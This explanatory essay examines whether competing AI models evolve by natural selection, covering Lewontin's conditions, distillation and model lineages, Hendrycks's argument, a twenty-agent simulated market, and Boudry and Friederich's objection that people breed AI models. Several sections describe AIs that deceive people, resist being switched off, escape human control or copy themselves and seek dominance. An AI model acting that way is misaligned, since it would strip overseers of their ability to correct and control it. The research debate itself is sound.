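# Variation, heredity and imitation among competing AI models

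## What natural selection requires, and what a population of AI models is

Natural selection is a process in which some kinds of thing become more common than others because they survive better or leave more successors, and those successors resemble them. Charles Darwin set it out in 1859 to explain how plants and animals come to fit their surroundings, and he later applied it to languages. The idea does not depend on genes. Economists have applied it to firms, and in the past few years some philosophers and computer scientists have applied it to AI models. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek replace their models every few months as they compete for the same customers.

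Natural selection can spread traits that no designer wanted, so if it acts on AI models, their makers' intentions are a less reliable guide to what future models will be like. AI companies also copy one another. Copying passes traits on, which selection requires, but it also makes competing models more alike, which leaves selection less variation to act on.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for natural selection comes from *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation). The different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents who contribute heavily to later generations tend to have offspring who do the same (heredity). Lewontin wrote that the population will change while these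 principles hold.

Biologists, including Lewontin, have since loosened the heredity condition. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains why in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller on average, even if height then stops affecting how many offspring anyone has. So it is enough for the trait to pass from parent to offspring, even if fitness itself does not.

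A test-tube experiment that Lewontin describes shows what each condition contributes. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA, a chain-like molecule, with an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. If a tube starts with equal numbers of each, after 8.2 minutes the original has quadrupled, the mutant has multiplied about seventeenfold, and the mutant's share has risen from 50% to about 81%.

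If any one of the conditions were missing, the mutant's share would not change. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so there was no difference in fitness and the mutant's share would stay at 50%. If the tube held only mutants, there would be no variation, and their share would stay at 100%. If each new strand had an equal chance of being mutant or original, whichever strand the enzyme had copied, there would be no heredity. Mutants would still be copied more often, but half their copies would be ordinary RNA, so their share would again stay at 50%.

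The conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin mentions culture as one that would work. They do not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat are under selection if one divides faster, so selection could also occur in an AI market where every company gains customers. The variation does not have to be random. Godfrey-Smith counts variation that somebody steers in a useful direction, and he thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. Deliberate design therefore does not by itself exclude AI models from the definition.

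### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network affect one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, developers begin by collecting and cleaning immense amounts of material, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they run this material through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers,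 and the training procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones, based on human ratings or, in mathematics and coding, on whether the answer is correct. After release, developers often update a model with more fine-tuning instead of repeating pretraining.

A trait can enter at any of these stages, and it can pass to other models by more than one route. For example, models sometimes develop a habit of flattering the user after reinforcement learning on human ratings. Every later version that the developer fine-tunes from those weights starts out with the habit. A newly pretrained base model doesn't inherit the weights, but the developer may well hire the same raters and give them the same instructions, which may bring the flattery back. The habit might also appear at another company if engineers there train a model on the first model's answers.

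That last route, called distillation, means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and more capable. It can be very cheap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Because it needs an existing teacher, distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, though it can help others catch up. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and a competitor can do the same with a model it does not own.

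Distillation copies a model's behaviour, whereas copying its weights requires access to them, which only some companies grant. Outsiders use a closed model by sending questions through an app or a programming interface and getting answers back. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and modify the weights. (Open source is a stricter term that also covers the training code and data.) The developer cannot recall the weights once they are released, so an open-weight model can go on having successors even if the developer loses interest in it or wants it to have none.

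Those successors are derivatives, models made from another model's weights. Besides fine-tuning, the common methods are attaching an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights; quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory; and merging the weights of several models into one. A distilled student that has none of its teacher's weights is not a derivative, however closely it resembles the teacher.

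### Inheritance from parents and from rivals

Biologists distinguish vertical transmission, in which an individual gets a trait from a parent, from horizontal transmission, in which it gets the trait from a contemporary that is not its parent. Fine-tuning is vertical, and repeated fine-tuning produces a tree of models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formally defines this tree as having one pretrained model at the root and exactly one parent for every other model. Distilling a rival's model and adopting a method from a rival's paper are both horizontal. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich, adds oblique transmission, from an older individual that is not a parent. Borrowing from a competitor's two-year-old model is an example.

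A family tree is a simplification even where the weights are public. The dataset behind *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) covers about 1.86 million entries on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and about 3.02 million recorded links from parent to child. If each model had at most one parent, there could not be more links than models, so either many models have several parents, as merged models do, or the records list some links more than once.

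When inheritance is strictly vertical, a better trait spreads because the lineages without it shrink. With horizontal transmission, a company with a worse model may copy the better trait and keep its customers, so the trait can spread without any lineage dying out. Boudry and Friederich think that selection explains less as such borrowing grows, because it becomes harder to say which lineage has succeeded.

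### Four candidates for the unit of selection

All of this assumes that we know which entities to count. Lewontin's principles apply to any entities that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, from molecules to whole species, and an AI market contains more than one kind that might qualify.

| Unit | What varies | What counts as reproduction | What counts as fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | Abilities, manner, size, refusals | Someone copies the file or makes a derivative | Downloads, number of derivatives |
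| A product line, such as Claude or Gemini | Abilities, price, speed, manner | The company releases a new version under the name | Share of usage |
| A training recipe | Methods, data choices, settings | A team trains another model the same way | Adoption by other labs |
| A firm | Staff, money, chips, priorities | Rare: former staff found a new firm | Survival, growth |

Weights come closest to the textbook case of heredity with variation. Copies are practically exact, and new variation comes from derivative models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) includes a family tree of one IBM base model and its 146 derivatives, which looks much like a pedigree.

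A product line is a less clear case, because a new version may share no weights with the old one. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that literal reproduction is unnecessary, since developers who train from scratch still reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. This reuse is enough for a later model to resemble an earlier one. Textbook definitions differ on whether reproduction is required, and Godfrey-Smith quotes one by the biologist Mark Ridley that lists it as a separate condition.

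Firms fit the strict reading least well. Godfrey-Smith discusses a population in which one type dies off faster than another and nothing reproduces. He concludes that such culling is part of natural selection but does not amount to it alone. A run of bankruptcies among AI companies would be only culling unless new firms took after the survivors.

The thing that gets copied may also differ from the thing customers use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes a replicator, which leaves copies of itself, from an interactor, which interacts as a whole with its environment and so causes some replicators to be copied more than others. Customers use a product, but another lab may copy only the recipe behind it.

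Whether a trait is winning can depend on the choice of unit. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, counting at most one download per user per day. Among models that appeared between August 2024 and August 2025, the lmstudio-community account had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. It mostly republishes other developers' models in compressed form. DeepSeek came next with 9.6%. Meta was not among the top ten developers, but a compressed version of its small Llama 3.2 model, published by another group, was among the top ten models.

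If we count each file separately, compression looks like a trait that spreads because users favour it, and the repackagers are doing better than the original makers. If we credit each download to the base model, the compressed Llama is one more descendant of Meta's model, and its downloads count toward Meta's total. Longpre and colleagues consider both methods valid and use the base-model method for some of their analyses.

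In biology, too, selection can favour a variant at one level and work against it at another. Lewontin describes a gene variant in house mice that gets into about 85% of the sperm of males that carry one copy, so selection among sperm strongly favours it. Males with two copies are sterile, so selection among individual mice works against it. Selection among groups also works against it, because mouse groups are small and sometimes every male in a group has two copies, so the group dies out. Similarly, a training method could spread to every lab because it is cheap, and the lab that invented it could lose its lead as a result.

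Selection also acts at different speeds on different units. Lewontin argued that it acts faster on things that turn over quickly and are copied unchanged. Open weights meet both conditions, and a hobbyist can make a derivative in an afternoon. Product lines change over months, and firms may last for decades.

### Meeting the conditions strongly or barely

Lewontin's three conditions are a minimum. Boudry and Friederich, drawing on Godfrey-Smith's later work, stress that a process can meet them to different degrees, so we learn fairly little just from knowing that it meets all three.

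The degree matters because a population can meet the conditions for natural selection and still change little. In the breeder's equation, a formula from animal breeding, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next is the strength of selection on the trait multiplied by its heritability, the fraction of a difference between parents that reappears between their offspring. Suppose the models that developers choose to build on score 10 points above the average model on some coding test. If successors keep 80% of that lead, selection raises the next generation's average by 8 points; if they keep 10%, by 1 point. If all the models had started within a point of each other, selection would raise the average by less than a point even with perfect inheritance.

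Selection sometimes produces no change. Godfrey-Smith borrows from the philosopher Robert Brandon an imaginary population in which richer individuals have more offspring and wealth has a heritability of 0.74. But offspring also tend to be poorer than their parents, by just enough that the distribution of wealth stays the same from one generation to the next. The more general Price equation has a separate term for this loss. The AI counterpart would be a market in which everyone imitates the best model and the imitations are always somewhat worse.

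People who accept Lewontin's conditions still disagree about what they imply for AI. Hendrycks argues that competing models meet them, and that traits that help a model spread will become more common, whatever its makers intended. Boudry and Friederich reply that people decide which models to build and keep, so the process is more like breeding domestic animals. A third view is that selection acts mainly on methods, which firms copy from successful rivals, so a model of imitation fits the industry better than a family tree does.

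## The view that competing AI models evolve by natural selection

In a 2023 paper written at the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet each of Lewontin's three conditions. He is mainly concerned with future AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, though he takes many of his examples from existing products.

### Why AIs would differ from one another

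Selection needs a population to act on, so it would not operate if a single AI became all-powerful almost overnight, as some writers have imagined. Hendrycks thinks it more likely that many AIs will improve gradually alongside one another, as they have so far, partly because several systems can work in parallel.

He expects these AIs to differ because their users want different things. An army, a manufacturer and a private person will each adapt a general model to their own needs, and some will be less scrupulous than others. In one of his examples, one company tells its agent not to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. He adds that variety is itself useful, because several different models combined tend to be more accurate than one, and a mixed population is less likely to fail all at once. Farmers plant more than one variety of seed for the latter reason.

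Variety among models is useful, but the market may not supply it. A bank might want three unlike models to check one another's work and find that the three vendors trained theirs in nearly the same way. Customers create differences when they adapt a model, but two agents with very different instructions may still run on the same weights. Agents could therefore vary a great deal while their base models vary little.

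The amount of variation limits how fast selection can work. Hendrycks cites Fisher's fundamental theorem, a result in evolutionary theory, for the claim that the rate of adaptation is proportional to variation. If three AI assistants start with equal numbers of users and grow by 10%, 20% and 30% a month, average growth is 20% at first. A month later the fastest-growing assistant has a larger share of users, so the average has risen to about 20.6%. If copying had already halved the differences, making the rates 15%, 20% and 25%, the average would rise only to about 20.1%. Halving the differences cuts the gain from selection to a quarter because the theorem uses the variance, which depends on the squares of the differences.

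### Why copying a rival counts as inheritance

Hendrycks calls heredity "retention" and defines it broadly. He thinks AIs meet the condition as long as developers make each generation by copying, learning from or being influenced in any way by the previous one. A developer might modify an old model, as Google keeps modifying the code of its Chrome browser. An AI might design its successor or generate the successor's training data, or a new AI might imitate an older one's behavior.

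In Hendrycks's argument, a trait does not have to come from a parent. In his opening scenario, companies with less capable designs copy more capable ones, and he treats this as part of the evolutionary process. He relies on the Price equation, which requires only that later individuals resemble earlier ones. He also answers the objection that AI changes too fast for anything to be inherited. He argues that each version only has to resemble the one immediately before it, so rapid change means that evolution is fast, and what matters is the number of generations, not years.

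His account of web browsers shows how far a company can go in imitating a competitor. Chrome offered features such as tabbed browsing and support for extensions, and it won users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which became slow and incompatible with many websites. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to a new browser, Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

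Chrome's technology clearly spread, which is what Hendrycks wants the example to show. But Microsoft is still in the browser business, and copying the successful trait made its browser more like Google's.

### Why some would spread faster than others

The remaining condition is that some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks points out that this is true of any product, because people buy more of some than of others and competitors imitate the popular ones, as when other companies copied TikTok's short videos. Accurate and efficient AIs will spread for ordinary commercial reasons. An AI that only appears useful may spread too, because people who rate answers reward what they believe to be true, and they are sometimes wrong. He also argues that an AI that is hard to switch off, perhaps because a company has built its daily operations around it, will tend to outlast one that is easy to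 switch off.

Hendrycks gives a short history of AI methods as evidence that competition already favours some undesirable traits. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that a person could inspect. The later AlphaZero received only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself. It was stronger and more general than Deep Blue, but its decisions were harder to understand. Large language models then gained abilities their developers had not planned, some of which were discovered only after release. He argues that developers gave up some control at each step in exchange for better performance.

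Researchers gave up hand-written rules and adopted deep learning, the training of large neural networks, because it worked better. This history supports Hendrycks's claim that performance can win out over transparency. But it is an example of people copying a method of building AI, and AlphaZero was not a descendant of Deep Blue in any stronger sense.

### A stricter version of the conditions

In an appendix, Hendrycks restates the conditions more precisely, following Godfrey-Smith. A population evolves a trait by natural selection if its members vary in the trait, the trait correlates with and partly causes the amount of information each member leaves behind, and the variation carries over to later members without "developmental bias".

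The causal requirement excludes coincidences. If a popular phone comes with an assistant that gives short answers, such assistants will gain users, but people may have chosen the phone for its camera. The requirement about developmental bias excludes changes that would happen without selection. If developers' training methods make every new model wordier than its predecessor, models will get wordier even if customers do not care about length and every model leaves equally many successors. A trend in the traits of AI models therefore does not by itself establish selection.

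In the appendix, Hendrycks also explains why he does not distinguish natural from artificial selection in his main argument. Developers choose which models to keep, but he thinks they mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Boudry and Friederich disagree because they think foresight and planning make a process less Darwinian.

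Hendrycks says that anyone who considers natural selection negligible must argue that it will not occur or that it will be weak. For it to be weak, he says, AIs would have to adapt slowly, differ little from one another and face little competition. Slow adaptation and weak competition are difficult to defend in an industry that releases new models every few months. Little variation is more plausible, because companies could compete intensely and still produce similar models.

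Hendrycks concludes from Lewontin's three conditions that the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) adds that the AIs themselves would then win the race to build AI, rather than any country or company. Hendrycks's conclusion about selfishness also requires the premise that selfish AIs spread faster than helpful ones, because Lewontin's conditions do not determine which traits will spread.

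### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more cautious about whether this is already happening. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and they argue that it may soon emerge from current trends.

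Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, as when a laboratory generates a hundred variants of a model, tests them and keeps the best five. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and people gradually lose control of it. Drawing on decades of experiments with evolving computer programs, they argue that self-interested copying in such environments reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

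The AI market has features of both breeding and natural selection. A company decides which models to train and release, as a breeder would, but customers choose which models to use and rivals choose which of its methods to copy. Once the company publishes a model's weights, it cannot control who makes derivatives. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call the distinction useful but argue that regulators will find it hard to apply until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

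Müller and colleagues think breeding also carries risks. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers have bred animals for traits that did not affect human control over the animals' reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape control. Partial control might also make things worse. An imperfect attempt to stop AI systems from reproducing would favour those best at getting around it, just as antibiotics kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. A system would not have to be very intelligent for this to matter, since even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates the mammals it infects.

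Müller and colleagues also expect AI to inherit traits in ways that most organisms cannot. Every copy of a fine-tuned model includes what the model learned in fine-tuning, so AI systems could pass on acquired traits. A blacksmith's children, by contrast, are not born with the muscles their parent built up at work. AI systems could also improve by design, whereas organisms depend on useful mutations.

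Competing AI models could also take useful parts from elsewhere. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by picking up a gene that an unrelated kind of bacterium has already evolved. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues argue that a language model could similarly work out what it needs to copy itself and survive, then find ready-made code that does it.

Inheritance of this kind speeds up adaptation, but its effect on variation depends on how much each borrower takes. Two species of bacteria that share a resistance gene become alike in their resistance but remain different in most other ways. Likewise, if AI companies borrow single techniques from one another, their models may converge on one trait and still differ in the rest. Training a model on large numbers of a rival's answers could make the two models alike in many traits at once.

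Müller and colleagues think some existing techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. One of their examples, according to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is the Darwin Gödel Machine. This program keeps an archive of AI agents, picks one, uses a language model to write a new version of it and tests the new version on benchmarks. It has variation, heredity and selection, but people choose the benchmarks, so it still seems closer to breeding than to natural selection. Boudry has also argued, in a published comment, that Müller and colleagues' paper overstates how near the danger is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) reject this charge in *Reply to Boudry*.

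### A simulated market with twenty agents

Hendrycks and Müller's group both rely mostly on theory, analogy and evidence from other kinds of evolution. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) wanted a concrete example of language-model agents evolving. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, they built a small market in which the agents were certain to meet Lewontin's conditions.

Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They all used one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any question. The researchers had the same model rewrite a plain two-sentence prompt "with variation" to produce the 20 starting versions.

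Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token they produced (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it. They then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the model rewrite that agent's prompt and gave the new prompt to a new agent. The agents did not know about the payments, had no memory of earlier rounds and received no feedback, so they could not plan around the rules.

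Both markets put the starting population under heavy pressure. At the initial accuracy of 37%, an average agent in the accuracy market lost about 215 units a round and would go bankrupt in about five rounds. It needed to answer 80% of the problems correctly to break even. In the token market, the average agent used 309 tokens for an answer that earned 100 units, so it would go bankrupt about as quickly.

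The researchers ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral version ten times, with no money or bankruptcies, in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents.

| Average over ten runs | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
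| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Starting lineages left at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

As expected, the agents' prompts changed to include instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" in the accuracy market and "Do not write a single word" in the token market.

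### What the neutral version was for

A language model that rewrites a prompt may tend to change it in a particular direction, for example by adding advice to work carefully. Accuracy could then rise over 25 rounds even if successful agents left no more copies than unsuccessful ones. The stricter version of Lewontin's conditions excludes this developmental bias. The neutral version kept rewriting and inheritance but removed selection, so any change in it had to come from rewriting or chance.

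Pilgrim and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the neutral version, although the average rose by 29 points, about half the rise in the accuracy market. The rise met the usual threshold for significance before they corrected for running twelve tests (p = 0.039), but not after (p = 0.117). With only ten runs, they could easily have missed a real bias, and they say they cannot rule one out.

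The researchers therefore rely on comparing each market with the neutral version at the end. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral version, 94% against 67%. The accuracy market's agents also used more tokens, but not significantly more, so the researchers do not attribute that difference to selection. The evidence from the token market is stronger, because accuracy and token use both fell sharply there, whereas without selection they either drifted upwards or did not change.

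The neutral version addresses a question that earlier work left open. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which language-model agents played a game where they could give to one another, and the better-performing half of each generation survived. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among agents built on GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes noted that they could not tell whether selection caused such changes or the models' new strategies were already biased in one direction.

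### Why accuracy fell when nobody penalised it

Although wrong answers brought agents in the token market no benefit, accuracy fell because accurate agents tended to use more tokens, and tokens cost money. Across all 1,751 agents that completed a task, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much better at multiplying five-digit numbers when it writes out the steps, which takes tokens. The agents that avoided bankruptcy had prompts that discouraged writing out the steps, and they passed those prompts on.

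The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral version, at 0.78, so it came from the underlying model and not from selection. Biologists call traits like these correlated traits. They make selection hard to steer, because selecting for or against one trait also changes others. Anyone familiar with language models could have predicted this link, but people may not notice other links until a trait they care about has declined.

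The agents that won in the token market were cheap and nearly useless. Pilgrim and colleagues say this resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks describes, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao also separate the danger from selfishness in their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* article, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*.

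The token market depended on buyers who paid the same for right and wrong answers, whereas most people would stop using a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are unlikely to succeed where customers check the work, but they expect the problem to arise where customers cannot or do not check. They did not test a market that charged for both errors and tokens, as most real buyers in effect do.

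### How selection used up the starting variation

Every new agent had exactly one parent, so the researchers could trace each final agent back to one of the 20 that started the run. In the neutral version, an average of 6.7 of the 20 starting lineages still had members at the end. The others had died out by chance.

In the token market only 1.3 lineages survived on average, and in eight of the ten runs every final agent descended from a single starting agent. The token market and the neutral version replaced almost the same number of agents, about two a round, so the extra loss of lineages came from selection, through bankruptcies and the rule that new agents copy one of the top five. The accuracy market kept 5.1 lineages, fewer than the neutral version, although it replaced only about a third as many agents. By the end its average agent made money, so bankruptcies probably became rare, while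 the average agent in the token market was still losing about 60 units a round.

Selection thus removed much of the initial variation. The final agents still differed, even within a lineage, because the model rewrote every prompt that it passed on. The population could keep adapting only because the experiment kept introducing new differences. A real market also needs a steady source of new differences, and companies that mainly copy the leader would add few.

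### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers built in variation and heredity by telling a model to produce varied prompts and by starting every new agent from a successful agent's text. Their results are good evidence that selection can change language-model agents quickly, and in directions nobody chose, when the conditions hold. The results have little bearing on whether rival companies' models differ enough, and inherit enough, for the same thing to happen outside the laboratory.

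Pilgrim and colleagues also acknowledge that their set-up was simple. They used one model and one kind of problem, and they adjusted some of the settings after a pilot. The agents did not trade, communicate or set prices.

Agents also could not copy one another's prompts, so an agent that was losing money kept its own instructions until it went bankrupt. Each new agent took its prompt from a single parent, so good instructions from different lineages could never combine. AI companies can copy their rivals and combine ideas from several of them, and a company that falls behind usually has time to copy before it runs out of money.

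One could also describe the same experiment as imitation. Suppose the 20 companies never go out of business. When one runs out of money, it scraps its prompt, adapts one from a company in the top five and starts again with fresh funds. Every number in the table would be the same. Pilgrim and colleagues themselves say their replacement rule stands for people who try different prompts, drop the ones that do badly and copy the ones that do well.

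The two descriptions are interchangeable here because an agent consisted only of its prompt and balance. A real company that copies a rival's method keeps its own staff, customers, data and older models, so it still differs from the rival in ways a replacement agent could not.

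## The view that AI models are bred by people rather than naturally selected

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI models meet Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding meets them too. Their argument, published in *Philosophical Studies*, builds on Godfrey-Smith's idea in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that a process can be more or less Darwinian.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

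Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in an imaginary space whose dimensions are features such as how accurately their members reproduce. Most wild animals and plants lie close together in this space, as paradigm cases of evolution by natural selection. Other populations are marginal cases. For example, empires grow at different rates but don't reproduce at any clear moment, and most computer viruses reproduce constantly but never mutate.

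One dimension is how accurately traits are copied. If a trait has a 90% chance of surviving each round of copying, and nothing restores it once lost, only about 12% of lineages still have it after 20 rounds. At 99.9%, about 98% do. But perfect copying would produce nothing new. Plant and animal cells make at most about one lasting error per ten billion letters of DNA, which preserves useful genes but still allows some mutations. Copies of model weights are almost exact. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks does not make clear whether new variation will come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers.

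Biologists picture possible designs as points on a map called a fitness landscape, where higher ground means greater fitness. On smooth ground, a population can climb towards a peak through many slight improvements. On rugged ground, a small change can be disastrous, and a good design may be out of reach because every route to it passes through worse ones. A lab that expects a new architecture to work better can sometimes avoid this problem by building all of it before releasing anything, whereas organisms have to survive at every intermediate stage. Boudry and Friederich think AI may advance through leaps like this, with developers replacing old systems instead of modifying them.

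Selection is also weaker when an individual's success depends little on its own features. Suppose two companies rent out the same open-weight model, and one gains more customers because it has more chips. Its copies multiply faster, but both companies' copies are identical, so the model's traits would stay the same however long this went on. Real markets lie between this case and one where customers compare models and always pick the best.

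### Who directs the variation and the selection

Boudry and Friederich consider the most important dimension to be how far intelligent agents direct the process. In AI development, people strongly influence which variants arise and which succeed. Engineers make changes they expect to help, much as aircraft designers rely on aerodynamics as well as trial and error. Companies then decide which models to release, update or abandon.

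Boudry and Friederich think guided selection matters more than guided variation. If a lab altered its models at random but kept only those that followed instructions most reliably, later models would still follow instructions more reliably. AI development therefore passes Lewontin's test, but it is far from the paradigm cases of natural selection.

### Tangled lines of descent

Companies also borrow from one another's products, and Boudry and Friederich expect open release to make borrowing especially common. This borrowing tangles the lines of descent, so natural selection "loses traction."

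Boudry and Friederich themselves mention a difficulty for this claim. Bacteria often acquire genes, such as those for antibiotic resistance, from one another, yet they still evolve by natural selection. The ancestry of the whole cell is tangled, but we can trace the gene, which spreads because it helps whichever cell has it.

Tangling would weaken selection among AI models only if borrowing were fast compared with the rate at which better models gain ground on worse ones. Bacteria usually divide many times for each gene they pick up from a neighbour, so cells with a useful gene have time to outgrow the rest. If two AI companies start with equal numbers of users, and one company's users grow by 20% a month and the other's by 10%, the first has about eight times as many users after two years. If the second company instead copies its rival, closing half of the remaining gap in growth rates each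 month, the first company's lead never exceeds about 19%. Both companies end up with the better trait, without either losing much ground to the other.

Tangled lines of descent also don't affect whether AIs will become selfish. A population of self-copying AIs that exchanged code would have very tangled lines of descent, and Müller and colleagues think such exchanges would make AI evolve faster. Boudry and Friederich need their other argument, about who does the selecting, to reject Hendrycks's prediction.

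### The comparison with domestic animals

Hendrycks expects competing AIs to become selfish partly because selfishness has succeeded in so much of the living world. Boudry and Friederich reply that it has succeeded where nobody was choosing which organisms reproduced. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Those dogs met Lewontin's conditions, since they varied, passed on their traits and left unequal numbers of offspring, but they became the opposite of selfish. Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to argue that it applies to AI, and then a narrower one, blind selection, to predict that AIs will become selfish.

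The disagreement is over what AI companies and their customers reward, which the objection leaves open. Hendrycks could accept everything in the objection about dogs and still think that companies under pressure will keep whichever AIs win business, including those that deceive people or resist being switched off.

Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Current AI models are fully domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Domesticated AIs are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to be as lethal as possible, just as some people have bred dogs to be vicious.

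Some researchers who study domestication would reject the test. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species emerged from a wider range of interactions than human control. National Geographic, describing their definition, points out that feral hogs and many dogs belong to domestic populations that people do not always control. Spengler, Tang and Dal Corso (2025) describe a shift in the field from theories of rapid, deliberate breeding to theories of slow, unconscious change.

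Boudry and Friederich's argument doesn't depend on the word "domestication", because it requires only that people decide which AIs have successors. But the research makes the comparison with domestication less reassuring. People can change a species without meaning to, by influencing which animals reproduce. Darwin called this unconscious selection and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Something similar happens when models learn flattery from human ratings. The company controls which models it trains and releases, but it still ends up with a trait it may not have wanted.

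### Whether markets select for dangerous AIs

Competition could also produce results that no company wants. Boudry and Friederich agree that products on a market vary, descend from earlier products and succeed to different degrees. They deny that this tends to make a technology more dangerous, citing mainly aviation and nuclear power.

Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources, measured by expected deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

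These examples show that competition does not always make a technology more dangerous. They are weaker evidence of what competition does on its own, because regulators set safety standards in both industries. Boudry and Friederich recognise this and make their conclusion depend on regulation, liability laws and customers who care about safety.

Boudry and Friederich also discuss two ways in which AI differs from aircraft and reactors. Regulators can list the main ways a reactor fails, such as losing its coolant, but AI has so many uses that they will struggle to list its failures in advance. Engineers also understand why a reactor works much better than they understand a large neural network. Boudry and Friederich reply to the first point that AI's many uses expose it to many tests, all set by people and none likely to favour selfishness. To the second, they reply that breeders managed for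 thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

Pilgrim and colleagues simulated a token market that is a useful check on this reply. Its agents weren't pursuing their own interests, which fits Boudry and Friederich's narrow claim. But the winners were still nearly useless, even though people had set the rules.

### If AIs reproduced without human control

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one scenario, in which AIs begin copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Such AIs would have gone feral, like farm animals that escape and breed on their own. If the copies varied, blind selection could then favour AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off, which they think would be gravely dangerous.

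Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution would still not be blind if an AI were intelligent enough to design its successors, because the AI would choose their traits deliberately. They do not claim that such an AI would be safe, only that natural selection would be a poor explanation of what it did.

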